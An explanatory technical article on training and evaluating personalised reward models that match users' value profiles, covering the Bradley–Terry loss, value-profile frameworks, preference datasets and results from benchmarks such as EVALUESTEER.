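# Training reward models on personalised preference data to match value profiles

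## Reward models, value profiles and how accuracy is counted

A reward model scores an answer to a prompt, and the score is meant to predict how much people prefer that answer. Chatbot developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model (the policy) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. Most reward models are shared, meaning one scoring function serves all users. A personalised reward model scores the same answer differently depending on the user. To do this, it needs either a record of the user's past choices or a value profile, which describes what a person or group considers important.

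Training reward models to match value profiles aims at steerable pluralism, in which a language model reflects a particular perspective on request. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguished this from two other ways a model could serve people who disagree: Overton pluralism, in which it gives the whole range of reasonable answers, and distributional pluralism, in which its answers vary in the same proportions as those of a target population. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as steerable pluralism and lists personalised reward models as one way to achieve it. The ordinary method falls short because it gives each answer a single number, and such rewards "can only reflect user preferences on average" (Adams, Hu and colleagues, *Steerable Pluralism*, 2025).

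### From choices to scores

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt and two answers, with a label that says which answer a person chose and which they rejected. The reward model is typically a language model with an extra layer on top that returns one number. Write r(x, y) for the number it gives to answer y on prompt x. Training then needs a rule that turns two scores into a probability of choice, and the standard one is the rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

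P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. With y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss on a single pair is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

and training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average of this over the whole dataset. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the loss is about 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is about 2.13.

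Only the gap between the two scores enters the formula, so a single score means nothing on its own. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, point out that scores of 100 and 50 explain a choice exactly as well as scores of 50 and 0. This causes problems with many users, because the model can end up with a very different scale for each of them, which badly skews the target for a policy trained on all their rewards at once.

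### Why one shared score fails

If 60 of 100 users prefer answer A to a prompt and 40 prefer answer B, a shared reward model still has only one gap d (A's score minus B's), and so one probability p = σ(d) that a user picks A. Gradient descent on the loss raises d in proportion to 1 − p for each of the 60 choices for A and lowers it in proportion to p for each of the 40 choices for B. These changes balance when 60(1 − p) = 40p, which gives p = 0.6 and a fitted gap of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41.

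This correctly describes the crowd, since a randomly drawn user prefers A with probability 0.6. But predicting choices with the model means picking the higher-scoring answer, which is A for everybody. That is right for 60 of the 100 users, so accuracy on this prompt cannot exceed 60%. More data from the same population will not help, because the model already fits the data perfectly and lacks only information about who is asking. If users are evenly split, the two answers score the same and the model's predictions are no better than chance. Poddar and colleagues show how this affects a policy trained on the shared reward. In a simulated maze where two groups of users wanted a robot to reach different goals, the policy settled on a wrong goal and served neither group.

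The remedy is to give the model something about the user, z, and to condition the score on it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, write the loss as

−log σ(r(x, y⁺ | z) − r(x, y⁻ | z))

where z may be a written profile, a history of choices, or anything computed from these. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, put the same idea more generally, as a reward that depends on the prompt, the answer and the user. If z reveals which side a user is on, the gap can be positive for the 60 and negative for the 40. Accuracy can then reach 100%, and the average loss on the prompt can fall from 0.67 towards zero.

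The 60% ceiling applies to one divisive prompt. Over a whole test set, the ceiling depends on how many such prompts there are. If users agree on 80 prompts out of 100 and split 60/40 on the other 20, a shared reward model can reach at most 92%. Poddar and colleagues built a toy dataset in which two simulated users rank four kinds of pet, agreeing on the best and the worst but disagreeing about the two in the middle. A shared reward model scored 94.9% on the full set and 63.3% on the disputed pairs alone. The accuracy of a shared model, and how much personalisation could improve on it, therefore depend heavily on which pairs the builders of a test kept.

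### Three kinds of value profile

One kind of profile comes from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have run since 1981 in almost 100 countries. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived two main dimensions from its answers. One runs from traditional values (religion, established belief) to secular-rational values, and the other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (individual autonomy). These dimensions are the axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, uses ten survey questions to place about 94,000 respondents on this map. Of these, 41% fall in the traditional and survival quadrant, 29% in the secular and self-expression quadrant, and the rest in the two mixed quadrants. The benchmark then rewrites each coded answer as a sentence,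 so a full profile is a list of around 200 statements that a language model can read.

The two dimensions explain 70–75% of the variance between countries, but they may not distinguish two people from the same country. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on this. In that study, 15,000 people in five countries chose among answers written to express one pole or the other. Most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but in every country a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four quarters.

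A finer instrument comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory started with 10 basic values in 1992 and grew to 19 in 2012. Researchers have tested it in more than 80 countries, according to *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*. *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* lists the 19 under four headings:

| Higher-order value | Values under it |
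| --- | --- |
| Openness to change | self-direction of thought, self-direction of action, stimulation, hedonism |
| Self-transcendence | benevolence (caring, dependability), universalism (concern, nature, tolerance) |
| Self-enhancement | achievement, power (dominance, resources), face |
| Conservation | personal security, societal security, conformity (rules, interpersonal), tradition, humility |

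The usual measure of a value profile is the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Respondents read 57 one-line portraits of a person, such as "It is important to her to care for nature", and rate from 1 to 6 how much that person resembles them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, use the standard scoring, which averages the ratings for each value and subtracts the respondent's overall mean. Someone who averages 5.7 on the nature items and 4.2 overall gets +1.5 for nature. Subtracting the mean corrects for some people's habit of rating everything highly, so the profile shows the respondent's priorities. This fits the theory, which arranges the 19 values in a circle where neighbours share a motive and opposites conflict, so no answer can serve all of them at once. The reliability of the scales varies, and in *An Empirical Comparison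 of Human Value Models* it ranged from 0.87 for care for nature down to 0.59 for humility.

The remaining kind of profile is free text. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked participants to describe their values, core beliefs and guiding principles in a few lines. Participants often mentioned honesty, hard work and empathy, but hardly anyone would reject these, so such a text may do little to distinguish one user from another. A language model can also write the profile. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues use a language model to generate possible reasons for a user's choices, keep those that help predict the same user's other choices, and turn them into a short persona, which in effect summarises the user's past choices.

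### Values and style

People also differ in the writing style they prefer, which is separate from their values. Ghate and colleagues vary four features of style independently of values: length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. Zhang and colleagues give a clear example of a difference in values, in which a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and one answer offers the support of faith while the other says that healing takes time.

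Ordinary preference data mixes users' values with their tastes in style. If the religious answer is also the shorter one and the user picks it, the choice could reflect religious belief or a dislike of long answers. Ryan and colleagues call this the problem of preference attribution. Data collectors can reduce it, as Kirk and colleagues did by telling the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, but they cannot remove it. A reward model may therefore become more accurate for a user by learning that they like bullet points, without learning anything about their values.

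### Prompting with a profile and training with one

A developer can supply z to a reward model through in-context conditioning, which places the profile or past choices in the model's input without changing its weights. This works immediately with any model that reads text, but a model trained only on pairs without profiles has not been trained to adjust its scores to a profile. A developer can instead train the model with the conditioned loss on data where the correct label varies with z, so that ignoring z raises the loss. Xie and colleagues note that prompting is limited by input length and requires extra computation, while training needs records of who the users are, which standard RLHF datasets lack. Developers can also combine the two methods by training a model with the user's history in its input.

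### Pairwise accuracy, value-profile accuracy and steerability

Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. Guessing gives 50%. A score difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 5.

Value-profile accuracy is calculated like pairwise accuracy, except that the correct answer is the one that fits a given value profile, whether or not any person chose it. If a devout user prefers the plain secular reply about grief one evening, predicting that reply is correct under pairwise accuracy but wrong under value-profile accuracy, which counts the religious reply as correct. Ghate and colleagues use value-profile accuracy and add an oracle setting, in which the model receives exactly the information that decides the pair. The gap between a model's ordinary and oracle scores shows how much accuracy it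 loses by having to find the relevant lines in a long profile.

Steerability is how much a model's choices change in the right direction when it gets a different profile. Adams and colleagues define a steerable benchmark in which every candidate answer has a score on each of several attributes, the target lists a desired level between 0 and 1 for each attribute, and the model has to pick the answer that suits the target it is given. High accuracy does not imply steerability. If 80% of users prefer A on every prompt, a model that always picks A has 80% pairwise accuracy but no steerability.

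Wang and colleagues found a less obvious version of this gap. They trained reward models with four of a user's past preference pairs in the input, then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on some of those pairs, using only swaps that reversed the correct answer to the new question. On average, only 14% of the predictions that had been right before the swap changed. The models were certainly using the history, though. On one two-user dataset, adding it raised one model's training accuracy from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new prompts reached only 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions appeared in the history. Adding an instruction to attend to the labels did not consistently help. Both models were small (about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters), so the 14% may not carry over to larger ones, but the same test works on models of any size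 and can reveal this failure when training accuracy is high.

### The main datasets

Three of the commonly used datasets contain data from real people. One of them, PRISM, holds 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 100, and each rating links to a survey with their demographics, stated preferences and free-text description of their values. All of them took part in English, and the sample leans white, Western and educated.

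Zhang and colleagues collected Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so disagreement on the same prompt is directly visible. Unusually, one model writes several candidate answers at once, under an instruction to represent diverse values. Zhang and colleagues did this because in 60–80% of cases, ordinary sampling produced no traditional or survival-minded answer among four, and a reward model cannot learn a preference between two kinds of answer if one never appears.

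Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. Its votes are linked to a user identity but not to a profile, so *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) had to derive persona summaries from each user's past questions. Most visitors leave very little data. Ryan and colleagues kept 131 of 13,383 users after dropping users with fewer than five pairs, questions that left little room for personal taste, and pairs on which five language-model judges largely agreed.

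The other common datasets simulate their users. PersonalLLM, by Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), has 10,402 prompts with eight answers each, from eight strong language models. A "user" is a set of random weights on ten existing reward models, and the user's score for an answer is the weighted sum of the ten models' scores. Zollo and colleagues offer these users as a difficult setting for developing personalisation methods, not as a faithful picture of human behaviour.

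The UF-P datasets by Poddar and colleagues are built from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers that a language model scored on several qualities. UF-P-2 has two simulated users, one who always prefers the more helpful answer and one who always prefers the more honest one. UF-P-4 adds a user for instruction following and a user for truthfulness. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all users agree, so the 49.8% that a shared reward model scored on UF-P-2 reflects this filtering and does not estimate how often people disagree. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, the test data has the same two or four user types as the training data, so it cannot show whether a method works for an unseen user, meaning one whose choices were not used in training. The simulated users also follow their rules without exception, which makes 100% accuracy possible in principle. Real people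 are inconsistent, and nobody knows the highest accuracy a reward model could reach for them.

### Four approaches and an objection

The easiest approach is to give an existing reward model the profile as text and rely on its general reading ability, which is what EVALUESTEER tests. Another is to train the model on preference pairs that each include the chooser's profile, so the same two answers can have opposite labels for different people. Developers can also learn each user's reward from a handful of choices, without a written profile, for instance by fitting a few personal coefficients on shared reward functions, as in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025). Or they can train one reward model per group, which pools the scarce data of similar people but treats them as alike. Sceptics reply that a shared reward model may be enough. They can cite Ryan and colleagues,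 who fine-tuned a shared model on plenty of data from the same two platforms and found that it beat every existing personalised method they tested on real users.

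## The case for giving an existing reward model the profile as text

The easiest way to personalise a reward model is to leave its weights unchanged and put the user's value profile in its input. The argument for this is that large language models are trained on text that includes sermons, party manifestos and advice columns, so a capable model should already be able to predict that a devout person and an atheist want different replies to a question about death. If it can, a shared reward model lacks only information about who is asking, which a page of text can supply.

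A text profile also has practical advantages. Users can read and correct plain sentences, which is hardly possible with a row of learned coefficients. Someone who loses their faith can edit one line, and the next score can reflect that. Developers do not have to train anything for each user, so the method works on a user's first day. It also works with proprietary models whose weights outsiders cannot change, and the profile stays usable when the developer replaces the model. The profile can come from a survey or, as in SynthesizeMe, from a language model that has read the user's past choices.

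Poole and Jahanbakhsh prefer values to other information about a user because, according to the psychology they draw on, values stay fairly stable from one situation to the next. Values can therefore guide a model on questions the user has never asked, whereas a record of choices shows how the user behaved in particular situations. But anyone who gets hold of a text profile can read it, and it may cover religion, politics and sexuality. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that the profile could also help someone write messages designed to persuade that user.

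Some evidence suggests that language models can use value profiles when generating answers. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) extracted value profiles from text and used them to steer language models that were predicting answers to opinion surveys. In the religion category, the profile raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4 from 44.5% to 57.4%, one of the larger gains reported. Predicting survey answers is a different task from scoring replies, however. EVALUESTEER tests reward models directly.

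### The construction of EVALUESTEER

Real preference data rarely shows whether a choice was based on values or style. Ghate and colleagues therefore designed their benchmark, published in October 2025, so that every pair had a known correct answer.

They picked 18 World Values Survey respondents, one for each combination of value positions with enough data, such as religious and materialist. Where several people shared a combination, they took the one with the most varied answers. They then paired each of these 18 value profiles with each of 16 style profiles, which cover every combination of two settings on the four style features. This gives 288 simulated users, each with a real person's survey answers and invented style preferences.

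The questions are based on 24 survey items, including the ten used to build the Inglehart–Welzel map. For each item, Ghate and colleagues searched PRISM for a real user's question on the same topic, so an item about immigration might lead to a question about border control. GPT-4o then wrote two answers that lean towards opposite poles of the item without quoting it, and rewrote them in contrasting styles. For the question "Should I believe in God?", one answer treats faith as one source of meaning alongside friendships, hobbies and humanism, while the other presents it as a source of purpose and comfort. The first answer is correct for a user whose profile includes the line "God is not important in my life".

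Each question yields six types of pair for each style feature. In four types, the answers take different stances, and the correct one matches the user's values. They share a style in two of these types and differ in style in the other two. In the remaining two types, the answers take the same stance, and the correct one has the style the user likes. This gives 18 value profiles × 16 style profiles × 24 conversations × 4 style features × 6 pair types = 165,888 pairs. Users with opposite profiles see the same two answers, so a model that ignores the profile cannot score well. The label-reversal test of Wang and colleagues has a similar purpose.

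Ghate and colleagues also used the oracle setting as a filter, keeping a conversation only if GPT-4.1 chose correctly every time. Three in-house annotators checked 200 of the answers and judged 98.6% acceptable.

The team tested six models. GPT-4.1-Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B are general chat models used as judges, which read both answers in a prompt and name the better one. Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B and Skywork-Qwen-3-8B are reward models in the stricter sense, because their developers trained them on preference pairs to return a score.

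There are eleven prompting settings. One gives no information about the user, one gives only the value profile of about 200 statements, and one gives only the four style statements. Three give both profiles, with an instruction to put values first, an instruction to put style first, or no instruction about priority. The last five repeat the settings that give information about the user, but add chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it chooses. The Skywork models do not write text, so they ran only in the six settings without chain of thought.

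### From 42% to 75%, and the distance to 99%

The best model's accuracy was 42% without context, about 75% with the full profile, and more than 99% with only the relevant statements. Supplying either values or style alone raised accuracy by about 12 points on average. The table gives more detailed results, in per cent, for the pairs whose style feature is confidence. The figures for length and reading difficulty are almost identical, and those for warmth are about 3 points lower.

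| Model | Style profile only | Both profiles, no priority | Both, values first | Both, values first, with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 60.6 | 66.4 | 67.3 | 73.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.5 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 69.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61.6 | 61.3 | 62.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3 | 61.3 | 59.6 | 54.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-3-8B | 59.8 | 62.7 | 62.0 | – |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 58.0 | 57.1 | 56.2 | – |

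The 75% is therefore a slightly generous rounding, although GPT-4.1-Mini did reach 75.1% for users in the secular and survival quadrant.

Ghate and colleagues expected 50% accuracy without context, because they had balanced the dataset, and they do not explain why the starting figure was only 42%. The style pairs are an unlikely cause. Exactly half of the style profiles specify each style, so a model with no information about the user that always chooses the same style is right half the time. Unless malformed replies counted as errors, the shortfall must come from the value pairs, where an accuracy of about 38% would bring the overall figure down to 42%. The models' own biases could produce this if most of the 18 profiles contain the views that the models choose less often, but this is a guess. The design does not make a low start inevitable, since Qwen-2.5-7B started at about 51%. The low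 start makes the improvement look bigger than it is, because 8 of the 33 points gained only raise accuracy to the level of guessing.

### What the 25-point gap shows

The models choose correctly more often when they see only the relevant line than when they see the full profile, which suggests that they can apply a value but often fail to find the right one. The full profile contains the same line among about 200 others, on topics such as bribery, trust in the World Trade Organization and whether the respondent has ever carried a weapon.

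The chain-of-thought results support this. The model is prompted to start by identifying which parts of the profile matter for the question. With this prompt, GPT-4.1-Mini gained 5 to 6 points in settings where values mattered, and nothing where it had only the four style statements, which take little searching. In one case about religious belief, it picked the faith-affirming answer for a secular user when it did not reason first. With reasoning, it found the profile's line about God and picked the answer that acknowledged secular alternatives. Qwen-2.5-7B gained 2 to 4 points. Gemini-2.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B did not improve, and with values first Llama lost 5 points. Ghate and colleagues suspect that switching off Gemini's built-in thinking and capping its output at 800 tokens hurt its results, and that Llama is less able to recognise which values are relevant.

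However, selection probably does not explain the whole gap. The filter guaranteed GPT-4.1's near-perfect score by excluding every conversation on which that model failed. None of the eleven settings gives the six tested models only the relevant lines, so some of the gap may reflect the difference between GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini.

Real people also give conflicting answers. In the sample profile that Ghate and colleagues print, the respondent agrees that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples but would not want homosexual neighbours. They also trust people of other religions but do not want to live next to them. The benchmark uses a single survey item to decide each value pair. A model that weighs the whole profile might reasonably choose the other answer, and the benchmark would count that as an error.

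The results for the two trained reward models are a bigger problem for the approach. Adding the 200 value statements to the style profile, with values first, raised Skywork-Qwen from 59.8% to 62.0% but lowered Skywork-Llama from 58.0% to 56.2%. Neither model averaged 63% in any setting. Chat models are trained heavily to follow instructions, including instructions about how to judge, whereas the Skywork models learned to score answers from ordinary preference pairs. The best EVALUESTEER results are therefore evidence for using a large general model as the judge, but little evidence for giving a profile to the kind of scorer that developers usually train for RLHF. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) similarly found that, on controversial topics, reward models fitted the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that prompting them towards a target group was not enough to fix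 this.

### Leanings that a profile has to overcome

Even without a profile or any other context, all six reward models favoured answers in which God is unimportant, national pride is low, authority deserves less respect, and self-expression and quality of life matter more than economic and physical security. They differed on abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted. Averaged over the survey items, the models were on the secular side of the Inglehart–Welzel map and leaned moderately towards self-expression. All of them did 1 to 2 points better for secular users than for traditional ones, a small difference given how strongly they leaned secular.

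The secular lean may be hard to train away. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) studies a different bias, which is how far reward models favour agency (pursuing one's own goals) over communion (care for others), and traces it to the pretrained language models they are built on. The bias persisted when the researchers varied the source and amount of preference data. If the secular lean has the same origin, the developer's choice of base model also sets the default that every user's profile has to counteract.

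The models also had default style preferences. Most favoured long, cold and difficult answers, though Gemini-2.5-Flash favoured short ones. More importantly, when the user's values and style preferences conflicted, the models followed style more often. Ghate and colleagues tested this with pairs in which one answer matched only the user's values and the other only their preferred style, with no instruction about which should take priority. On average, the models chose the style match in about two thirds of cases, 33 percentage points more often than the values match. For Skywork-Qwen the gap was 47 points.

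Models still favoured style over values when Ghate and colleagues cut the profile to four statements of each kind, including at least one relevant value statement. The preference for style was therefore not simply due to four style statements being easier to find than one value statement among 200, which limits how much a better search of the profile can achieve. These conflicts between style and values make up a sixth of all pairs, so choosing style in two thirds of them lowers accuracy by about 11 points. That is nearly a third of the average model's shortfall from 100% when it has both profiles and no stated priority.

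Whether these are mistakes is debatable, because nobody had told the models to put values first, and the benchmark counts the value-aligned answer as correct only by convention. Many people might prefer a short answer they half disagree with to a long one they endorse. But telling the models to put values first raised GPT-4.1-Mini's score by only 1 point and Gemini-2.5-Flash's by less.

### What synthetic pairs leave out

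GPT-4o wrote every answer in the benchmark, GPT-4.1 decided which conversations to keep, and a third OpenAI model scored highest. That may be a coincidence, but a model could find it easier to recognise values in text written by a related model. The instructions also let GPT-4o state a value openly, with phrases such as "For someone who values family above all else". A reward model can match wording like this to a line in the profile without much understanding of either. Ordinary chatbot answers express values less plainly, and GPT-4.1 removed any conversation that was too subtle for it.

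Ghate and colleagues accept this and describe their setup as an upper bound on steerability, since real conversations would add complications. They also note that the "misaligned" answer is sometimes only more neutral, that all the questions are in English, and that real users do not always choose in line with their stated values. With only 24 questions, a few unusual ones could move the averages. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and the better ones were either small or run with their thinking switched off. Stronger models that are allowed to reason may well have narrowed the gap since, given how much reasoning helped GPT-4.1-Mini.

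### Adding a selection step

If the difficulty is finding the relevant value, a developer can do the finding separately and pass on only the result. Poole and Jahanbakhsh took this route, citing EVALUESTEER as one of their reasons. For each of Schwartz's 19 values v, they compute

s_v = u_v · r_v

where u_v is the user's score for the value, measured from that user's own average, and r_v is the value's relevance to the query. A language model sets r_v to 0, 0.5 or 1. The two values with the highest products go into the prompt with short definitions and an instruction to align the advice with them.

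Suppose a user asks whether to accept a promotion at a mining company against their parents' wishes. The user scores +1.5 for care for nature, +0.6 for achievement and −0.9 for tradition, and the relevance scores are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Multiplying each score by its relevance gives 0.75, 0.6 and −0.45, so the prompt names nature and achievement as targets. It also lists relevant values with negative scores, here tradition, as ones to play down. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh removed this list, the answers matched the profiles less well. Under this formula, an irrelevant value scores zero and so outranks a relevant value with a negative score. Someone who rates every relevant value below their average could therefore end up with an irrelevant target, unless the code has a separate rule against it.

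To test the method, they reused the value profiles of 959 people in the United States from a separate study and chose 152 that differed as much as possible, eight for each value. A language model wrote 1,501 scenarios in which two values from different parts of Schwartz's circle conflict, each ending in an open request for advice. In a sample of 10,000 real chatbot requests, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found a tension between values in 25% of those asking for personal advice.

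Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated the answers. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each answer expressed each value, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared the resulting order of values with the order in the user's profile. The table below gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. A second model rated the logic of each answer from 1 to 5.

| Condition | Match with profile | Logic |
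| --- | --- | --- |
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Demographic details in the prompt | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Trained adapters alone | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Trained adapters and selected values | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Telling the model the user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity had almost no effect. Giving it the full profile helped a good deal, and naming two selected values helped more and also improved the logic. The order was the same on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with 0.067 for demographics, 0.214 for the full profile and 0.354 for selected values. This is good evidence that a long profile dilutes the relevant information, since the shorter prompt contained less about the user and worked better. However, the shorter prompt also included explicit instructions on what to promote and what to play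 down, so the comparison does not test selection alone.

The evaluation misses any value that the classifier overlooks, because the same relevance scores determine both the target values in the prompt and the values that count in the comparison. Ratings also vary between language models. When Kim and colleagues had several models rate the same texts for a value, the models disagreed in 48% of cases about whether the text supported or opposed it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used the same rater for every condition, and its scores correlated at 0.48 with human ratings. Their second measure, which accounts for how strongly an answer expresses the values as well as their order, ranked the six conditions in the same way.

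Human readers noticed a much smaller difference than the correlations suggest. In a study with 51 participants, selection raised the perceived presence of the target values only from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale. The increase was statistically significant and ratings of the other values did not change, so the prompt worked as intended. The gains were uneven, and self-enhancement values such as power and achievement were the hardest to bring out. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these values conflict with the model's cautious and prosocial defaults.

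In their best condition, Poole and Jahanbakhsh combined prompting with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a frozen model. They trained one adapter per value, using pairs of answers where one expressed that value strongly and the other did not, so they didn't have to train anything for a particular user. But they used the adapters to change the policy, and did not train or test a personalised reward model.

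The selection step could still come before an existing reward model. A classifier would read the prompt, the product would determine which two values to select, and the reward model would be given only those. EVALUESTEER's oracle results give reason to expect a large gain from this with a judge as capable as GPT-4.1, though neither team ran the experiment. But the oracle took the relevant line from the benchmark's answer key, which no classifier has. That line was also a specific statement. "God is not important in my life" settles which answer about faith a user should get, whereas a low score for tradition leaves some doubt. A classifier that assigns the same relevance for everyone will also miss cases where a question involves a value for one person but not for another, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge.

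## The case for training on preference pairs labelled by written profile

Ordinary preference data gives each pair one label and no description of the person who chose, so a reward model that ignores profiles can fit the data as well as any other. The two Skywork models in EVALUESTEER were trained on data of this kind, and giving them 200 value statements raised one model's accuracy by about two points and lowered the other's by about the same amount. Supporters of training on profile-labelled pairs attribute this to the data, because they think a reward model learns to use a profile only if the correct label in its training set depends on the profile.

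Attaching profiles to existing preference pairs helps only if people with different profiles would label those pairs differently. If everyone prefers an accurate answer to an inaccurate one, a thousand copies of that pair with different profiles all have the same label, and the model can fit them without using the profiles.

### The recipe

The developer first needs profiles. Most of the systems below use a language model to infer them from users' past choices, because few users fill in surveys.

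The pairs can come from people, as in PRISM and Community Alignment, or from models. To generate them, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, and a judge given the profile picks the one that person would choose. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) applies this to real users' requests: a reward model conditioned on the user's persona scores several candidate answers, and the scores determine the preference pairs. It uses the pairs to train the policy, but they could also train a reward model. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) also relies on synthetic preferences. It treats reward modelling as meta-learning, in which the model learns to infer a user's reward function from a few labelled choices. Generated pairs are cheap, and a developer can make as many divisive ones as needed. But the quality of the labels depends on the judge, and judges often miss the relevant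 line of a long profile, as EVALUESTEER's 25-point gap suggests.

The model then takes the profile z as text, along with the prompt and the answer, and is trained to lower the conditioned loss. Finally, it is tested on unseen users to check that it hasn't just used each profile to identify a user and memorised that user's preferences.

### The same pair under opposite profiles

Suppose a user writes that her father can no longer live alone and asks what to do. Answer A explains how he could move in with her, and answer B explains how to find a good care home. The training set contains this pair twice:

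| Profile in the input | Chosen | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Looking after one's parents is a duty." | A | B |
| "Nobody should give up their own plans for relatives." | B | A |

Let d be A's score minus B's. A model that ignores the profile has the same d in both rows, so its average loss is

L(d) = ½[−log σ(d) − log σ(−d)] = ½[ln(1 + e^(−d)) + ln(1 + e^d)]

The average loss over the two rows is lowest at d = 0, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.69. If the model scores A 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13 on the first row and 2.13 on the second, which averages 1.13. For any nonzero d, the model gets one row right and the other wrong, so its accuracy is 50%. It can bring the average loss below ln 2 only by using the profile. For example, a model whose gap is +2 under the first profile and −2 under the second has a loss of 0.13 on both rows and an accuracy of 100%.

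The reward model also has to learn which answers go with which profiles. If its score is a(x, y) + c(z), where c depends only on the profile z, then c cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's, and adding the profile improves nothing.

How strongly training pushes towards this depends on the share f of pairs that appear in both versions. If users agree on all the other pairs, reading the profile can lower the average loss by at most f × ln 2, which is only 0.07 for f = 10%. Real datasets may offer less, because people who write their own prompts hardly ever judge the same pair, so a model has to infer the effect of a profile from pairs that are only loosely similar.

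A model trained on reversed labels may still not learn what a profile means. If there are only two profiles, it can tell them apart by any word that occurs in just one of them. Wang and colleagues suspected similar shortcuts in their models. A developer therefore needs many profiles, worded in many different ways.

### How much a written profile preserves

The recipe assumes that a short text can hold enough information about a person to predict their choices. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this information such a text holds. Most of their data is ratings, such as answers to opinion surveys or judgements about whether a comment is toxic.

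Sorensen and colleagues built a system with two parts. The encoder, a prompted language model with no further training, reads some of a person's ratings and writes a bulleted list of values that might explain them. The decoder takes this list and a new question and predicts that person's rating. They trained only the decoder, a 9-billion-parameter model, using half of the raters, and tested it on the other half.

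To measure the information in a profile, they trained a second decoder without any information about the rater and compared the two on the test raters:

usable information = (average loss without the profile) − (average loss with it)

On a US opinion survey, for example, the loss was 0.987 with no information about the person, 0.870 with a profile in the input, and 0.829 with up to 32 of the person's ratings in the input. The profile therefore reduced the loss by 0.117 and the ratings reduced it by 0.158, so the profile kept 74% of the information that the ratings provided. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the four larger datasets, and its last column gives the share of information that the profile kept.

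| Dataset | No information | Demographics | Value profile | Past ratings | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpinionQA (US opinion survey) | 52.0 | 61.0 | 60.3 | 62.3 | 74 |
| Hate speech | 70.5 | 70.7 | 74.8 | 76.3 | 76 |
| DICES (toxicity of chatbot conversations) | 71.8 | 71.6 | 75.7 | 77.0 | 71 |
| ValuePrism (moral judgements) | 59.2 | – | 77.3 | 77.9 | 94 |

The 94% accuracy on ValuePrism is less impressive than it looks because the dataset's "raters" are written values, rights and duties, each treated as a person, so the encoder only has to recover a text that already exists. For real people, accuracy is 71–76% and depends on a good encoder. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the profiles behind these results. When a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote them instead, accuracy on DICES fell to 69.9%, below the score with no profile.

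Demographic details added almost nothing on hate speech and toxicity. On the opinion survey they did slightly better than profiles, mostly because the questions were political and the details included political ideology. Ideology alone gave 59.2%, and demographics and profile together reached 62.4%.

Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether the decoder was responding to the meaning of a profile. For each question, they took the two profiles whose predictions differed most and asked Gemini to match each profile to its prediction. For example, one question asked whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, and one profile put the collective good first while the other put individual liberty first. Gemini matched them correctly in 80–96% of cases, depending on the dataset. Guessing would give 50%, and Gemini could do little better than that if the decoder used profiles only to identify people.

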